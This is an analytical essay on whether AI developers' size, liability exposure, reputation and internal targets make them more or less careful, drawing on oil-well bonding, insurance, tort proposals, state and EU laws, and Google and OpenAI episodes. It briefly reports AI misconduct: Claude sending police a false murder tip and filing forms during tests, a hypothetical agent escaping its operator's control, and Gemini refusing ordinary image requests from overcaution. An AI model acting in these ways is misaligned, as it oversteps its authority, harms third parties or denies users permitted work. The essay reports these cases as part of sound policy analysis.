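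Ringleb and Wiggins observed firms entering industries, though, and inferred the motive. Van ’t Veld and colleagues point out that small firms might have entered even if no large company had handed hazardous work to them, because a firm that can escape large claims through bankruptcy has lower costs and can undercut its rivals. The judgment-proof problem would then still explain their entry, but deliberate evasion would not. Another study from 1992 used the same data and found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries had split up their production. But *Corporate Judgment Proofing*, a reply to the law professor Lynn LoPucki, examined financial data on almost all American public companies and found that they rarely arranged their affairs to escape liability. Perhaps large companies use small ones for a few hazardous tasks without trying to shield all their own assets from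 claims.

Liability can also favour large companies. In van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, it does so if accident prevention has strong enough economies of scale. Roughly, a company twice the size must have no more accidents in total while spending the same on safety per unit of output. AI developers have economies of scale in testing, since one set of tests covers every copy of a model. But a model with a hundred million users has many more opportunities to do harm than one with a million.

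The best evidence comes from Texas, where a law passed in June 2001 suddenly made small oil and gas producers pay for risks they had been able to leave to others. A producer is supposed to plug its wells when they run dry, but one that goes bankrupt can leave them as "orphans", which leak methane and contaminate groundwater. The law required every producer to post a bond, a guarantee from an outside company that would pay if the producer did not. The bond's price depended on the producer's finances and safety record.

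Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the Texas bond rule by comparing producers that had bonds with those that did not yet need them. Each producer had to post its bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply.

Small producers reacted strongly. According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share went from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5%. Departing producers orphaned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. Small producers' violations of water protection rules fell by about a third, while the American Economic Association's *Risky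 business* (2019) reports no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% across the state, or 51% after allowing for changes in neighbouring Louisiana.

Some of this improvement came from producers taking more care, and some from the worst producers leaving and larger companies taking over their production. Both benefit the public, but only the first involves a company accepting less risk. The totals therefore overstate how much individual companies changed their behaviour once they had more at stake.

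The bonds did not solve the problem for good, either. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 and found that owners tended to sell low-revenue wells to smaller companies. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had stayed with their owner. The gap was about 9 points for wells that went from large companies to small ones. Small companies may simply be better at getting a little more oil out of old wells, and theirs were more likely to keep producing. Even so, a large company can own a hazard while it is profitable and sell it when it becomes expensive. In April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan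 wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

These findings apply only partly to AI. They support the idea that companies take less care when someone else will pay, and that they change their behaviour when they have to pay in advance. But the "large" producers in Boomhower's study included any with more than about $1 million of annual revenue. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so even a fairly modest company can afford the cleanup. The study compares companies that could pay with companies that could not, so it provides little evidence about whether a developer worth $1 trillion would be more careful than one worth $50 billion.

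AI differs from these industries in other ways. A guarantor can inspect an oil well and look up decades of claims, but nobody has comparable records for frontier models. Occupational cancers take years to appear, so a company can pay out its profits and close first. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, call this "looting". A cyberattack using an AI model could happen within days of the model's release, while the developer is still in business, but someone might misuse published weights years later. And a company worth $200 million can hardly afford to train a frontier model, so the judgment-proof companies in AI are more likely to be those that adapt other developers' models or build products on them.

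### What AI developers can lose in court

AI developers already face expensive claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility, and other families brought similar cases. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That case concerned how Anthropic obtained training data rather than harm from a release, but it suggests how large a claim a big developer can survive. The settlement was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic, but it would have bankrupted most startups.

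Such claims frighten insurers because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at the same time, whereas thousands of insured houses rarely all burn in the same year. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for losses instead of paying an insurer to cover them.

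Ordinary businesses that use AI may also struggle to get insurance for it. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, were asking regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A business that cannot get this insurance will probably press the AI developer to promise to cover its losses, and only a developer with plenty of money can make that promise credibly.

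A lack of insurance could make a rich developer more careful, because its own money would be at stake. In Shavell's model, insurance encourages the right amount of care only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, the insured company has less reason to prevent accidents. Insurers would find it hard to judge whether a developer's tests had missed a dangerous ability, since even the developer may not know.

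A company with few assets often saves money by going without insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they could never have been made to bear. A company in that position will rarely buy cover voluntarily, and its victims go uncompensated.

Governments could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) describes the drawbacks of both rules. A minimum can shut out small companies whose activities would do more good than harm, and compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is. For AI, a high minimum would also leave the market to the incumbents,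 who have the most to lose from delay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make developers pay for risks so large that no court could collect the damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current American law falls short because victims generally have to prove negligence, and because courts can award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's actual loss) only in limited circumstances. He wants strict liability for harms from advanced AI, and punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

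Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion. No developer could pay $10 trillion, so ordinary liability hardly deters the release. Suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a related but much smaller incident, in which an AI agent escapes its operator's control and does $5 million of damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after such an incident, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The developer would then have the right incentive before the catastrophe happened.

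Weil's punitive damages scheme works best on rich developers. A startup worth $200 million could not pay $10 billion, so its expected loss would be only about $20 million, a fiftieth of what Weil intends. This is a strong reason to combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance, as Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By February 2026 he was arguing for insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Tying the requirement to capability makes sense because a company's size does not determine how dangerous its models are.

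The proposal has serious problems. Someone has to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a jury's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Courts might also refuse to award so much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. In the example, they are 2,000 times the compensation.

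Developers might also prevent small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, for instance by training a model not to misbehave in the ways that usually lead to lawsuits. Weil accepted that this was a real danger in a reply under his forum post. He suggested that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the large risk are correlated, so that a developer pays most where preventing one also prevents the other. This would help in principle, but courts would have to estimate that correlation as well. Some catastrophes might also come without any smaller incident first, and Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concedes that his mechanism would not work for those. He also concedes that liability cannot sensibly make one developer pay for the harm that follows when its release provokes rivals to hurry.

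Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. In reply, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could make insurance so much more expensive that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect. Weil seems right that liability gives developers an incentive to take care, but that incentive depends on their being able to pay. For the largest risks, regulators would have to act before any harm occurs.

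### Laws that depend on a company's size

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates' revenue, have the heaviest duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will be similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed covered developers that spent heavily on computing, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version uses the $500 million revenue threshold and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

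Revenue is a convenient threshold because companies already measure it, but it is a poor measure of danger. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing can stay below the $500 million threshold while training a very capable model. The threshold spares small companies paperwork they would struggle to handle, but it also exempts some that could do great harm.

The fines are also too small to affect many release decisions. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and about ten minutes' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. Fixed fines therefore matter less as a company grows. A public finding that a company broke its own safety policy might hurt it more than the fine.

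The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by linking fines to turnover. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models depend on capability, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", however small its developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with more than €500 million of turnover, the maximum fine is about eleven days' sales. The maximum is proportionally heavier for smaller developers, and a startup with €50 million of turnover could lose almost four months' sales.

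Unlike a fixed fine, a fine that grows with turnover rises with the cost of delay, so a company's growth need not make breaking the rules more attractive. But the maximum fine is eleven days' sales, and a developer may expect to pay less or nothing. If it sees a one in four chance of paying the maximum, its expected loss is less than three days' sales, which it might accept to release a month before a rival.

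## Does a valuable reputation make a company more careful?

Customers can punish a company much more heavily than most regulators can. A company pays a fine of eleven days' sales once, but if it permanently loses a tenth of its customers, it loses more than that every year. A valuable reputation can therefore make a company careful even where the law is weak, though it is much more effective against mistakes everyone can see than against rare disasters.

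### Klein and Leffler's model

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them. In their model, managers care only about money. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they tell each other what they find, and they all abandon a seller that cheats.

Let *π* be the yearly profit from selling good quality, beyond what the company could earn by using its resources elsewhere. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, and *G* the extra profit from secretly selling poor quality for one year. After a year of cheating, the company has gained *G* and lost all its later profits, which are worth *π*/*r* if they would have continued forever. In its simplest form, the condition for honesty is

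*π*/*r* > *G*.

Suppose an AI developer makes a profit of $1 billion a year from subscriptions and the interest rate is 10%. Its future profits are worth $10 billion today, so it would not skip safety tests to gain $2 billion if that meant losing those profits. A developer that makes only $100 million a year has future profits worth $1 billion, so it would skip the tests for the same gain.

In the model, a company may cheat even when its customers are perfectly informed. If competition pushes prices down until they only just cover costs, *π* is zero, and the company cheats because losing every customer would cost it nothing. Buyers have to pay a premium to give the seller something to lose, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". A price war between AI developers could therefore make them less careful, even if their customers were as watchful as before.

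Since the model counts future profits, a small company can have a lot to lose if it expects to grow. Profits of $100 million that grow by 5% a year are worth $2 billion at a 10% interest rate, twice as much as profits that stay flat. But a startup that is about to run out of money has little expected future profit to protect. Klein and Leffler point out that a seller has no reason to be honest in a sale it knows is its last. A startup with six months of cash left may reasonably think that a risky launch is its only chance of having any customers.

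### Many products under one name

Selling several products under the same name is called umbrella branding. Klein and Leffler observe that if one bad product makes customers buy less of everything a company sells, the profits from the whole range help guarantee the quality of each product.

Suppose the developer that makes $100 million a year adds nine equally profitable products under the same name. Its future profits are now worth $10 billion, while the gain from skipping tests on one product is still $2 billion. It will run the tests if a failure would cost it more than a fifth of its total future profits.

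In the rule for when to wait, adding products increases *L*, the loss from a failure, but doesn't necessarily increase *C*, the cost of delaying one of them. A company therefore has a clearer reason to be cautious when it grows by adding products than when it grows by selling more of one product, which increases both *L* and *C*. This fits Google's fear in 2022 that a chatbot's mistakes would reduce trust in its other products.

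The effect is weaker when all of the company's products run on one AI model. Delaying the model then delays every product, so *C* grows with the product range too. The company also saves money on all of its products at once by testing the model less.

A company can try to protect its main brand by releasing a risky product under another name or calling it an experiment. Google did both with Bard, but investors still blamed Google for Bard's first public mistake.

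### When customers cannot punish a failure

Reputation makes a company careful only if customers notice a fault, trace it to the company and are able to leave. Let *d* be the probability that cutting corners causes a failure for which customers blame the company, and *s* the share of future profits it then loses. The condition becomes

*d* × *s* × *π*/*r* > *G*.

Suppose the developer with $10 billion of future profits would gain $100 million by skipping some tests. The probabilities here are invented.

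| What the tests would have prevented | Probability of failure and blame | Share of future profits lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent wrong answers | 90% | 5% | $450 million |
| A major cyberattack using the model | 1% | 50% | $50 million |
| The same attack, ten years later | 1% | 50% | $19 million |

The developer tests for wrong answers because they would cost it more than the $100 million it would save by not testing. It does not test for the cyberattack, even though customers would react ten times as strongly to an attack, which might also do billions of dollars of damage to other people.

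Tracing harm to the company responsible can be especially hard with AI. A hacker may use several companies' models, and police who receive a false tip may never learn that a machine wrote it. When buyers cannot tell who made a bad product, Klein and Leffler note, the damage falls on the whole industry, and each company bears only part of it. Anthropic's Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder and filed visa forms during tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). The public found out from Anthropic's own report. If a company loses customers over such reports, it has a reason not to look for incidents, which is an argument for requiring every developer to disclose them, as the White House now does.

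Klein and Leffler suggest in a footnote that people are more likely to hear about a large company's failures because more of their friends and relatives buy from it. Frequent purchases also help customers notice faults, and most AI customers pay monthly or by usage. But leaving is harder for a business that has built its software around one company's model and would have to retest everything with another.

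The model also covers only harm to customers. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital that isn't the developer's customer, the hospital has no business to withdraw. The developer's customers may sympathise with the hospital, but they may also prefer a model with fewer safeguards. Claude Fable 5's overly broad safeguards inconvenienced its customers and mostly benefited other people.

Some evidence suggests that companies pay most attention to the risks that embarrass them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Hardly any of the 200 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities,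 which experts had rated among the most severe risks. However, discrimination has been illegal for decades, so legal risk may explain this pattern as well as reputation does. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed at the time.

### Bard's telescope and Gemini's soldiers

Google announced Bard on Monday, 6 February 2023. In one of its first adverts, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday. Alphabet's shares fell by 7.7% that day, from $107.64 to $99.37, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion over wrong AI chatbot answer* (2023). They fell by about another 4% on Thursday and did not return to their old price until early April.

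Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard got a fact about astronomy wrong, but the mistake was probably only part of the reason. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also blamed a disappointing company event and a fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had just demonstrated its own chatbot. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% during the day before giving up some of the gain, according to iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad*. A few days later, an independent researcher found that Microsoft's demonstration had also contained mistakes, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but Microsoft's shares did not fall by a comparable amount. Investors seem to have worried less about Google's mistake than about what it implied for the company's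 competitive position, and that worry could just as easily make a company rush a release as take more care over it.

The fall in the share price may have led Google to test Bard more, but there is little sign that it delayed the release. A spokesperson said that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which Google was starting that week with a group of outside "Trusted Testers", according to B&T's *Alphabet Loses $144 Billion After Bard AI Blunder* (2023). But Google had announced those testers on the Monday, before anyone had reported the mistake. Pichai also asked employees to spend two to four hours each trying Bard. Google still opened Bard to the public six weeks later, despite its reviewers' doubts.

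Google reacted more strongly a year later. In February 2024, users of its chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, asked for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and got Black and Asian people in uniform. Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February. The following Monday, Alphabet's shares fell by 4.4%, cutting its market value by roughly $80 billion. The shares were back above their price before the fall on 18 March, after Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering putting Gemini into iPhones.

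Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become far more cautious than intended. Pichai called the pictures "completely unacceptable" and promised changes to how Google tested and approved new products. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature to return within weeks, but it took six months and was at first available only to paying subscribers.

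This is better evidence that reputation can make a large company careful, because Google gave up a popular feature for half a year. But the feature brought in little money, so withholding it was cheap. While Gemini still could not generate images of people, Google also went ahead with AI-written search summaries, where a wrong answer about medicine could do more harm than an absurd picture.

Bard's mistake and Gemini's pictures put no one in much danger, but they were costly because they were easy to understand, easy to share and obviously Google's. A model that could help someone break into a power company might cause no embarrassment at launch. Gemini's pictures also resulted partly from Google's attempt to avoid a different embarrassment, because earlier image generators had tended to draw doctors and executives as white men. A company that wants to protect its name may concentrate on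 preventing embarrassing failures and neglect dangerous ones.

### Does safety win business customers?

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November stock-market listing, Anthropic tells investors that its emphasis on safety attracts business customers, who are its main market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety research and building models that companies want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". If so, Anthropic's reputation for safety becomes more valuable as its sales grow, and a careless release could destroy it.

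Anthropic's sales are at least consistent with this. In April 2026 it overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp sees only its own clients' spending, but it can compare AI developers within that group.

There are simpler explanations for Anthropic's success. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes it largely to the company's early focus on business customers, while OpenAI was best known for a consumer product. Anthropic's models were also very good at writing software. The company's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several unpopular models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and customers' objections to how Anthropic kept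 their data. None of these reasons suggests that customers had come to see Anthropic as less safe.

The dispute over data retention shows that safety measures can put customers off. A developer can watch for misuse more easily if it keeps records of what people ask its models, but many businesses do not want a supplier to keep their confidential information. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system that monitors for misuse automatically without retaining the data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). It evidently thought that customers wanted both monitoring and privacy, or at least would not accept monitoring that compromised their privacy.

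Anthropic has also lost a very large customer because of its principles. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The dispute was about how a customer could use the models, not whether to release them, but it shows that a reputation for caution can repel some buyers while attracting others.

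Much of the disagreement arises because "safety" covers different things. A bank wants a model that does not leak its data, invent figures or delete its files. Anthropic can earn money by preventing these things, because the bank will notice them and know whom to blame. The bank gains much less if the same model refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Some safety work serves both purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions and to admit what it has done. We can't tell from Anthropic's sales figures whether customers would pay for safety work that only protects other people.

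A good test would be whether businesses pay more for the safer of two equally capable models. Price seems to matter a great deal to them. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing. In Klein and Leffler's terms, cheap rivals reduce the premium that gives Anthropic a financial reason to protect its reputation.

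### Can an established brand afford more mistakes?

An established company may also be less careful because it expects customers to keep trusting it after an incident. Suppose a careful company has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a given year and a careless one has a 20% chance. Suppose also that customers are 99% sure that an established company is careful, but only 60% sure about a startup. After one incident at each, they should still be 96% sure about the established company, but only 27% sure about the startup.

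Alphabet's quick recoveries are consistent with this. Google's search engine kept about nine-tenths of its market through both episodes, partly because it is the default on most phones. Character.AI and Google settled some of the same lawsuits over harm to young users. Google was barely affected, but Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Money can also protect a company, as a good reputation does. xAI, a much younger company with a very rich owner, has survived repeated scandals over its chatbot.

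But customers also expect more from a company they trust. Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild's *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006) studied US car recalls between 1975 and 1999 and found that makers with better reputations suffered more in the market after a recall. Jeff Dean made much the same argument to Google's staff in 2022. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers see a failure as bad luck or as a broken promise.

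A large company can have more money to lose than a startup even if the public is more forgiving of it. Investors valued OpenAI at around $29 billion in early 2023, less than a third of the market value Alphabet lost in one day. If a disaster would have driven away all of OpenAI's customers and put only 3% of Alphabet's value at risk, Alphabet would still have had more to lose in dollars. But OpenAI's survival would have been at stake, so its managers may have felt a smaller loss much more keenly.

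## How do targets, spare resources and routines shape managers' choices?

How much a loss matters to managers depends on what they compare it with. Losing $400 million barely matters to a company that has beaten its target by billions, but it matters a great deal to one that was about to meet its target or has only $300 million left. Organisation theorists use this idea to explain why the same managers accept a risk one year and refuse it the next. Growth tends to increase a company's targets and spare resources. It also puts more people and procedures between a risky idea and its release.

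### Targets and slack

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of people who want different things and never fully agree, rather than the textbook single mind that maximises profit. The company sets a minimum, called the aspiration level, for each goal, such as sales or market share, instead of working out the best possible compromise. While results stay above this level, people mostly carry on as before. When results fall below it, managers look for a remedy. They usually start with something close to the problem and similar to what they did last time, and they stop at the first remedy that seems good enough.

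Companies often deal with conflicting goals one at a time. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, give the example of a company that first smooths out its production and then turns to satisfying its customers. An AI developer might similarly try to gain users in one quarter and deal with complaints about safety in the next, without anyone deciding how much safety to give up for more users. Such a company hardly has a single risk tolerance, because its willingness to take a risk depends on which goal its managers are focused on at the time.

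Cyert and March's theory also includes slack, the resources a company has beyond what it needs to keep operating. Slack pays for things the company can cut in hard times, such as research with no product in view. Google's first chatbot started as one engineer's side project, and a company without much slack would probably not have tolerated it. A large safety team can also be slack, since it is easy to pay for in a good year and fairly easy to cut in a bad one, unless customers or the law require it.

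Managers take their targets from the company's own past and from its rivals. *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (Greve, 2003) describes how General Motors' share of the American car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. GM was still very profitable and the world's largest carmaker, but its managers were used to a larger share. They started making cars jointly with Toyota, bought stakes in Asian carmakers and created a new brand, Saturn. They also persisted with a $40 billion factory programme, though they had announced it before the decline became obvious. Managers of even a very large company can therefore feel that it is failing and take big risks to recover.

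Researchers often model a target that adapts to experience as

*Aₜ* = *a* × *Aₜ₋₁* + (1 − *a*) × *Pₜ₋₁*.

This year's target, *Aₜ*, is a weighted average of last year's target and last year's performance, *Pₜ₋₁*, where *a* is the weight on last year's target. The larger *a* is, the more slowly managers change their expectations.

Suppose an AI developer's revenue has doubled every year, so its managers expect 100% growth, but growth then settles at 40%. If *a* is 0.1, the target falls to 46% within a year, leaving growth only slightly below it. If *a* is 0.8, the target is still 88% after one year and 71% after three. Long contracts for computing power and investors' forecasts probably make it hard for a developer to lower its targets quickly. A company that had grown very fast could therefore miss its targets for years even while its sales rose by 40% a year.

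### One developer in three states

March's later paper with Zur Shapira, *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), reviewed research on how executives think about risk. It concluded that managers give little attention to probability estimates and a lot to whether they will hit critical targets. Managers also distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling, because they believe they can control the risks they take. The rule about when waiting is worthwhile requires multiplying a loss by the change in its probability, and if March and Shapira are right, many executives never do this even roughly.

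In 1992 March and Shapira turned these observations into a model in which a company's resources rise and fall with luck. In each period the company's managers choose how much risk to take by looking at one reference point at a time.

- Managers who look at the survival point, where resources run out, take less risk the closer they are to it.
- Managers who look at the aspiration level from below take more risk the further they have to climb.
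- Managers just above the aspiration level are careful, since a loss would put them below it. As slack builds up they become bolder again, because they can lose money and still meet the target.

A developer might want to have $2 billion in cash at the end of the year. It can release a model now, with an 80% chance of gaining $300 million and a 20% chance of a failure that costs $400 million, for an average gain of $160 million. Or it can test the model for longer and gain $180 million for certain, which is $20 million more than the average gain from releasing now.

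| State | Cash now | Cash if it waits | Cash if it releases now | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of slack | $5 billion | $5.18 billion | $5.3 billion or $4.6 billion | Free to do either |
| Just on target | $2 billion | $2.18 billion | $2.3 billion or $1.6 billion | Wait |
| Below target | $1.75 billion | $1.93 billion | $2.05 billion or $1.35 billion | Release |
| Close to collapse | $300 million | $480 million | $600 million or bankruptcy | Depends on what managers look at |

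The developer has just raised money and has $5 billion. Neither releasing nor waiting threatens its target, so its managers can follow their curiosity or their conscience. A year later, the model, the tests and the rivals are the same, but the developer has spent most of the money and has $1.75 billion left. It now releases, because waiting would make it miss the target, while releasing gives it an 80% chance of meeting it.

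After some bad luck the developer has $300 million left. Managers who look at the survival point will wait, because releasing brings a one in five chance of bankruptcy. Managers who still have their eyes on $2 billion will see that neither option gets them anywhere near it, and may go looking for a bigger gamble. (Its owners can lose only $300 million of the $400 million, so for them releasing is now as good on average as waiting.)

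The model therefore also needs to explain which point managers look at when things go badly. A 1980 experiment by Dan Laughhunn, John Payne and Roy Crum suggests that the threat of ruin strongly affects their choices. The researchers gave 224 managers choices between options that would leave them below a target return. When no ruinous loss was possible, 71% preferred the riskier option. The researchers then introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, and 64% of those 75 switched to avoiding risk.

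The evidence on slack is more limited. In a separate article on investment by Japanese shipyards, Greve (2003) found that high performance slowed asset growth, as the theory predicts, but slack had no effect.

### Danger and routine

A rival theory predicts that companies in trouble become less adventurous. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a threat to an organisation's vital interests narrows its members' attention and moves control up to a few senior people. The organisation then falls back on what it knows best. They based this argument on a review of existing research, much of it on individuals and small groups under stress. As Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out, they did not think rigidity was always bad, since a familiar response can work well against a familiar threat.

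Whether threat rigidity makes an AI developer safer depends on the developer's routines. A developer that clings to its routine of testing each model for six months will test the next one for just as long, but one that clings to its routine of launching something every few weeks will keep launching, even when the launches are the source of the danger.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, counted six studies of how companies' risk-taking responded to performance below target. Four suggested that companies took more risk as performance worsened, and two suggested that they took less. They proposed that size explained the difference, because managers of large companies, which can survive several bad years, focus on the target they missed, while managers of small companies, which are closer to failure, focus on survival.

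They tested this on 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders, using 178 yearly observations from 1974 to 1995. Their measures of risk-taking included how fast a company added machinery, which it could not easily get rid of if orders dried up. They compared each company's return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) with a target based on its own recent past.

When returns fell further below target, small shipbuilders tended to have less machinery and large ones more. The estimates imply that if return on equity fell another 10 percentage points below target, the smallest company, with 538 employees, would have about 7% less machinery than otherwise. The largest, Mitsubishi, with 78,104 employees, would have about 31% more. The effect changes direction at roughly 1,600 employees. The Mitsubishi figure comes from the far end of a fitted line, so the direction of the effect is more reliable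 than its size. The difference between small and large companies remained after Audia and Greve allowed for cash flow, which suggests that a shortage of cash doesn't fully explain how the small companies responded.

The results were weaker when Audia and Greve used return on assets and a broader index of factory expansion. Small companies still cut back, but large ones showed no clear response. Performing worse than other shipbuilders had no reliable effect on either group. By the broader index, large companies expanded less than small ones at any given level of performance.

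Eleven companies in one unusual industry are too few to settle the matter, but a much larger study points in a similar direction. Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016), in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, followed 14,760 new Swedish companies in professional services for up to eight years. The youngest and smallest tended to expand when they were beating their targets, while older and larger ones tended to expand when they were missing them. Among companies close to failure, larger ones were less likely to try to recover by expanding, but older ones were more likely to. Most companies in the study started with fewer than two employees, so "larger" means something very different here than in shipbuilding.

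If the shipbuilders' pattern holds in AI, growth makes a developer take more risks in bad years, because missing a target no longer makes its managers think of bankruptcy. That could happen even if large developers are more careful on average. But a shipbuilder could play safe by not building, whereas an AI startup that is running out of money may see releasing its model as safer than waiting, especially if a failure would mostly hurt other people. All of these theories define risk as uncertainty about the company's own results, so a developer could be very cautious in that sense while exposing outsiders to a great deal of harm.

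### OpenAI's "code red"

In December 2025, outsiders could see unusually clearly how OpenAI, a large developer, reacted to disappointing results. The company was in no immediate danger of collapse. Investors had recently valued it at $500 billion, and ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. But it had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and had annual revenue of only about $20 billion, so it needed to keep growing very fast.

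In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and declared a "code orange", the New York Times reported. He said that a new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included an explicit aspiration level, a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

Then Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In early December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. He wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, which prepares a personal daily briefing. Those responsible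 for improving ChatGPT would hold a daily call, and Altman encouraged staff to change teams temporarily.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay it to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for many months, so the code red may have had little influence on the date.

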